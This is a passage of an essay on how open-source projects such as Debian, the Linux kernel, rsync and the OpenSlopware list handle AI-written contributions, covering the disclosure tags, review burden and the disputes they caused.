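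The ballot wasn't about employment, so its result is weak evidence of whether Debian's developers worry about their jobs. A developer could fear for her own job and still see no point in a ban, since Debian's rules don't affect how many programmers other organisations hire.

Both sides do raise the issue of unpaid work. Geiger warned that reviewing AI-written submissions could burn volunteers out, and that newcomers who depend on a model never learn enough to replace them. Spreemann objected that people who submit AI output often leave the extra care and work to someone else. Haber argued instead that AI used responsibly lets volunteers spend more of their limited time on work that requires judgement and expertise.

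They could all be right about different contributors. An experienced developer who uses an agent to update a package she knows well saves time and needs little of a reviewer's time. A newcomer who submits a model's attempt at an unfamiliar package may save a weekend but take up a reviewer's afternoon. Haber's policy requires the newcomer to understand and test the work first, but that depends on people judging their own understanding, which Geiger complains newcomers can't do.

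### What Linux requires

The Linux kernel, the core of every Linux distribution, also accepts AI-written code. Every kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the sender certifies that they have the right to submit it. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line and requires the person who adds it to review all the generated code, check that it complies with the kernel's licence and take full responsibility for it.

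*Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also asks contributors to disclose their use of a tool when it created a meaningful part of a contribution, but not when it only corrected spelling or completed a name. Contributors should explain which tools they used, which parts those tools affected and how they tested the result. If a few prompts produced most of the code, they should include the prompts.

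Individual maintainers decide what to do with this information. They may treat the patch like any other, give it lower priority than human work, ask the sender to explain it, or reject it outright. Contributors may use AI, but maintainers do not have to review the result.

Until October 2026, the kernel project also expected contributors to leave a permanent record of AI use. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, had pushed for written rules at the maintainers' yearly summit in 2025, and the first version arrived with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the model they had used. In July, Brauner (2026) shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little useful information.

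Many contributors ignored even the short tag. Jeff Layton wanted to abolish the requirement because not everyone followed it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, replied that developers should get people to follow it, since he wanted to know when he was reviewing AI-assisted work. Their exchange appears in a July 2026 message from Layton. Another developer told the kernel mailing list that 706 changes in an early version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, had the tag, and wanted the project to either enforce the rule seriously or drop it.

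The share of changes tagged as using AI later rose to about 10% of the 18,533 in Linux 7.3, but developers believed far more people were using AI than the tags showed, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Some contributors didn't know about the tag and others left it out on purpose, so maintainers couldn't assume an untagged patch was human work. They agreed to drop the tag at their summit in Prague on 8 October, with Kroah-Hartman now in favour, and by November the kernel's instructions no longer mentioned it.

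Headlines such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) exaggerate the change. The maintainers still want to know how people made their patches, but they want that information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers can read it there, but it doesn't become part of the kernel's permanent history, so someone investigating a fault years later would have to search old emails.

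LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects to this, arguing that nobody will be able to tell whether AI caused the kernel's faults. The tag would not have been a reliable guide either, because many people left it out. The post also warns that companies could escape Linux's copyleft licence. In the United States, people can claim copyright only in the human-written parts of a partly AI-generated work, so the post argues that hiding which parts AI wrote will make the licence unenforceable. That claim is too strong, because much of the kernel is older than language models, and a company that copied it would still be copying code that people wrote. The worry is more reasonable for new parts that AI mostly wrote.

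### Torvalds and his own patch

When the developer Laurent Pinchart argued that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, scorned the idea of restricting tools. He sarcastically suggested that developers might as well give up compilers to prove that they understood their programs. He expects people to "understand what they are doing". In July he had told critics of AI coding on Linux to "Fork It. Or Just Walk Away".

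The comparison with compilers is weak because a language model may fill gaps in a request without anyone noticing. But Torvalds does not want developers to trust a model as they trust a compiler, since the kernel project holds them responsible for every line. His argument is hardest to apply to the contributors maintainers complain about most, who believe they understand a patch and discover they don't only when someone asks about it.

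Torvalds tested the approach himself in October, using Claude Code on an old problem that slows a computer down when many processors read the same file at once. Claude wrote the code and tests under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks. In an artificial test the new code was 23 times as fast, though he said no real workload would gain that much. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in a particular order, and raised concerns about how the code freed memory. Torvalds handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the problem before.

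Experts also submit patches with race conditions when they write all the code themselves, so the fault isn't evidence that Claude did worse than a person would have. The case does suggest that even someone who understands the kernel as well as anyone needs a second person to review their patch. It also shows how AI can create work for colleagues even when it goes well, because someone now has to finish a promising patch that might never have existed without it.

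The kernel's rules for bug reports are meant to move more of that work back to the sender. An AI assistant that finds a bug must try to write a program that triggers it, then write a fix and check that the fix works. It must state anything it could not test and leave the sending to a person. The rules are based on the assumption that an assistant able to find a bug can almost always fix it too, though Daniel Stenberg has less confidence in AI's fixes. Even if that assumption is too optimistic, a failed fix may show that the bug wasn't real before a maintainer has spent an hour on it.

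The kernel's procedure works only if the agent reads it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, agents seldom opened a project's AI rules unless told to. A careful user can point the agent to the procedure, but it is meant for careless users, who may not do so.

The Linux kernel now receives so many AI-driven fixes that Torvalds says he will stop mentioning them. In *Linux 7.4-rc2* (2026), his announcement of a test version that November, he reported an encouraging sign from BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs safely inside it. A maintainer had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point. If they do, the reports may be a backlog of old bugs that maintainers can clear, rather than a permanent increase in their work.

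### Using AI without submitting what it writes

Some projects look for a position between Linux's and Zig's. Spreemann said the AI policies of GCC, a widely used set of compilers, and the programming language Rust inspired his proposal, "Debian is created by humans". It would let contributors ask a model why a package fails to build and use the answer to find the fault, but they would have to write the fix themselves. Zig's stricter policy also bars contributors from sharing ideas that came from a chatbot.

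Spreemann draws the line there because it affects who has to deal with the model's mistakes. A wrong explanation wastes the contributor's own time, but if the contributor submits a wrong patch written by the model, a reviewer has to find the mistake. The line also fits the Trio trial, in which people who asked AI only about concepts learned about as much as those without it.

The middle position has drawbacks too. It would apparently stop someone who writes poor English from sending a bug report that a model had translated. It also excludes good code from experts who would have checked it. It is even harder to enforce than a full ban, because someone can read a model's fix and type out nearly the same thing. Spreemann's proposal relied on trust between contributors, as Debian's other rules about their work largely do.

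### The rsync dispute

In mid-2026 a dispute arose over the use of AI in rsync, a program that copies files between computers. It saves time by sending only the parts that have changed, so many backup systems depend on it. Andrew Tridgell, a well-known programmer and one of rsync's creators, first released it in 1996. After version 3.4.3 broke some people's backups, users searched the project's history and found changes credited to "tridge and claude". Many of them blamed the AI. Tridgell, who was open about using AI, replied in a post called "rsync and outrage".

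The new version broke backups that had worked before, and Claude had helped with some of the code, but these facts don't establish that Claude caused the fault. A joint credit shows who worked on a change, but not who wrote a particular line, who chose the design or how carefully Tridgell checked it. Nor is it evidence that he accepted Claude's code without understanding it, as many critics assumed, and he knows rsync better than almost anyone.

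Tridgell's defenders pointed out that he had been fixing long-standing security problems that people kept reporting. Security fixes often make a program refuse something it used to allow, so even a correct fix will break a backup script that relied on the old behaviour, whoever wrote the fix. AI could also have contributed indirectly. When AI tools help outsiders find flaws faster, a maintainer has to make more changes in less time, and some will go wrong even if he writes them all by hand.

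The standard way to find the change that introduced a fault is to test a version halfway between the last good release and the first bad one, then repeat the search in whichever half contains the fault. With 100 changes between two releases, this takes about seven tests. It can show whether Claude worked on the change that broke a given backup. Even if Claude did, one fault would be weak evidence that AI makes rsync less reliable, because rsync had bugs before Claude. Better evidence would come from comparing how often releases broke things before and after Tridgell began using Claude, allowing for how many security fixes each release contained.

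Apart from the bug, some critics objected that Claude might have reproduced other people's code and that Tridgell could not claim copyright in what it wrote. One suggested that distributions such as Debian keep an older version of rsync and add only the security fixes. That would avoid some of the new code, but someone would have to adapt each fix to the old version, which can introduce new faults.

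None of the proposals in Debian's vote would have removed rsync. Even Geiger's proposed ban covered only work done for Debian itself, such as packaging and documentation, not the outside programs that Debian distributes. Jackson wanted to keep AI-written code out of all those programs but conceded that this was impractical because too many of their developers use AI.

Tridgell's critics could find the AI-assisted changes only because he had credited Claude. If he hadn't, they would probably have treated the fault as an ordinary bug. Disclosure helps reviewers and lets users make their own choices, but when it also attracts abuse, the most honest developers get the most abuse, and other maintainers may conclude that it is safer not to disclose their use of AI.

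### The Open Slopware list

Some opponents of AI want to identify and avoid programs that contain any trace of it. One of them created OpenSlopware, a list on Codeberg of open-source projects that contained AI-generated code, offered AI features or showed signs that their developers used coding assistants. The name comes from "slop", slang for poor AI output. According to *Collaborative project to document AI-contaminated FOSS*, supporters of AI harassed the list's creator into taking it down. Other people had already copied it and continued the work.

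One of the continuing versions also recommends AI-free alternatives. According to its introduction, quoted in *Open-Slopware*, the project aims to raise awareness of AI use in popular open-source software, and it asks people not to harass anyone. A user who objects to how companies train models has good reason to want such a list, because packages are rarely labelled for AI use and reading the history of every program on a computer would take months.

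The list is much less useful for judging quality, because it treats very different projects alike. It has counted a file of instructions for coding agents as a sign of AI use. As a user of the discussion site Lemmy objected, the maintainers may have added that file for outsiders and never used an agent themselves. The same user thought it bizarre to include KeePassXC, a password manager. KeePassXC allows AI-written contributions and encourages people to disclose them, but a maintainer reviews every change, however small and whether or not AI wrote it. Someone worried about careless code might reasonably prefer KeePassXC to a project with no AI and hardly any review.

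Critics also say the list shames volunteers for opening a chat window. One complained that an earlier version had reportedly included a project because its developer once learned something from Claude. That complaint concerns a single entry, but after the anger directed at Tridgell, maintainers have reason to be uneasy about appearing on a public list of offenders, even one that discourages harassment.

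People on both sides report hostility. The original list's creator gave up the project because of it, and developers who use AI describe pressure to hide it. These are individual accounts, and they don't show which side behaves worse or how common the abuse is. The targets are mostly unpaid, and neither the list-keepers nor the maintainers among them have any influence over what AI companies train on or whom employers hire.
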